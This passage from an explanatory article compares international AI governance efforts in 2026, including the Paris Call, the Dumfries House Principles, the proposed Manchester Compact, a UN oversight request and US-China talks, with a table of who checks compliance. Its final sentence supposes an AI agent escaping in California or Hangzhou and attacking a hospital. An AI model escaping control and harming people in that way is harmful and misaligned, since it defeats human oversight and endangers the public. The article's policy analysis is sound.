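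The Canadian version of the text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée and the Dutch government published a version that adds "verification", so the text may have been edited until the last moment.

The French group CeSIA complained about enforcement of the Paris Call, and Stanciuc noted that it lacks shared risk limits. Its signatories also set no deadlines, so critics have no date by which to judge progress. An earlier pledge suggests why this matters. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit or during it, while Mistral and Zhipu had published nothing by then. The deadline probably made some companies hurry, and it let outsiders see which ones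 had missed it.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Trump administration still sent Bessent, the minister who leads its AI talks with China, to take part in the discussion in Paris.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A weaker text attracted more of the big companies. King Charles met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then held weeks of confidential talks with participants and published the text, a set of ten principles, on 4 December.

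According to the principles summarised in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), AI should serve people and the environment and be safe and honest by design. Its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles describe caution at the frontier as "common sense", and AI as an essential engine of progress that can create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

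The Ditchley Foundation's aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles carry no penalties, although people could later quote them back at the companies, as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues. Thesis9 also reports that leading companies put their names to the principles. Ditchley's announcement, however, names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people contributed, and an employee can join a discussion without the company promising anything. The only company representative quoted in the announcement is OpenAI's George Osborne, who welcomed the result.

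It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken even a firm promise to be cautious with its most advanced models, because reasonable people could argue for years about whether it had been cautious enough. A critic can, however, check whether the company has a way to shut down a model during training.

### Britain's compact and the UN request

Two other proposals would include the leading AI states and ask more of them. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the group in 2027. In Prime Minister's Office, No 10's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he set out four guardrails:

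1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute had just told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

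Unlike the September Call, the G20 includes both leading AI states. But only five of the Call's original twenty countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) are G20 members in their own right, and neither of the Call's sponsors is a member.

According to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Britain is likely to have trouble reconciling American reservations with Chinese ambitions. Xi could accept the first guardrail almost unchanged, since he told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. Trump has talked of guardrails too. The trouble will probably be over the third guardrail, outside checks on developers, which neither Trump's administration nor China has endorsed in any joint call. Because the G20 works by consensus, Burnham could easily end up with an agreement on human control that leaves out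 the independent experts.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work of persuading countries. A year would also be quick for the UN, which took almost two years to start its global AI dialogue.

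Trump had said he opposed global regulation four days before Guterres spoke, so American support looks very unlikely. China has asked for a UN institution since 2023, so it should find the request easier to welcome. How its diplomats respond to the proposed independent oversight would help show whether China objects to outside checks themselves or only to Western sponsors.

### Who checks and what follows a breach

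| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | To exchange views and communicate about incidents | Each other | A complaint, or an end to the talks |
| Military understanding | Two governments, according to Bessent | To involve humans in military decisions | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
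| San Francisco declaration | The US and eight or nine partners | To protect AI technology and supply chains together | The members | Probably less cooperation |
| Paris Call | Nine states, nine companies | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, shared warnings | National authorities and outside evaluators | Criticism, plus any penalty in national law |
| Dumfries House Principles | Companies, academics and others | Shared values | Nobody | Criticism |
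| Manchester Compact, proposed | G20 members | Four guardrails | Independent experts | Not settled |
| UN framework, requested | All UN members | To manage AI risks | Independent oversight | Not settled |

The United States and China have accepted no outside checks on their AI developers under any existing arrangement. The Paris Call includes such checks, but neither government is part of it. The Compact and the UN framework would include both governments and outside checks, but neither arrangement exists yet.

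Penalties are weak everywhere, but a company that breaks a specific promise may still face consequences. The EU can fine a Paris Call signatory if breaking its promise also violates the AI Act. In the United States, regulators can treat a false public promise to customers as deception, which gives companies another reason to prefer vague words like "appropriate".

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

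The Tsinghua expert quoted by aisafetychina thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the United States and China was unrealistic. She recommended starting with narrow subjects where both face the same danger, such as communicating about incidents and exchanges on how to evaluate models. Officials who solve small problems together learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. If they agreed on a definition of a frontier model, for example, diplomats could use it in a later agreement with more members.

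Keeping small promises can also build trust, but only if an unreliable partner would find them hard to keep. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 50% chance that the United States is a reliable partner. A reliable partner would report a serious incident promptly 90% of the time, and an unreliable one only 50% of the time. After three prompt reports, Chinese officials should raise their estimate to about 85%. But if the reports are so harmless that even an unreliable partner would make 85% of them, the estimate rises only to about 54%. An unreliable partner can also easily exchange views, so years of polite meetings might build very little trust, while reporting an embarrassing accident at a leading company would build much more.

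Critics worry that small steps relieve the pressure for larger ones. A president whose voters want action on AI can point to a dialogue with China, and a company facing a testing law can point to the principles it helped write. A government can also refuse any one initiative more easily when there are many, because it can claim to prefer another.

Nuclear history supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They later negotiated limits on their arsenals. But the crisis had frightened both governments, so the hotline may have had little to do with the later treaties. The partial test ban removed most of the radioactive fallout that had angered the public, and both countries then carried out more tests than before, almost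 all underground. A treaty banning every test didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

The worry that direct talks reduce pressure to accept international oversight is probably overstated for the United States. Trump was rejecting international control of AI before the dialogue existed, and nothing suggests that he would have accepted it if the talks with China had failed. The likely alternative to the incident channel was no channel. The worry is more serious for China, which says it wants a global institution. Direct talks give China equal standing with the United States without any inspectors, which could make a UN body with real powers less attractive.

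So far there is little sign that the talks are leading to wider cooperation. Both governments stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks after announcing the dialogue, though that is little time to build trust. Brookings lists expansion to international cooperation among the issues the two sides still have to address. The two governments could start by letting others use the incident channel, since an AI agent that escapes in California or Hangzhou could just as easily attack a hospital in Nairobi.
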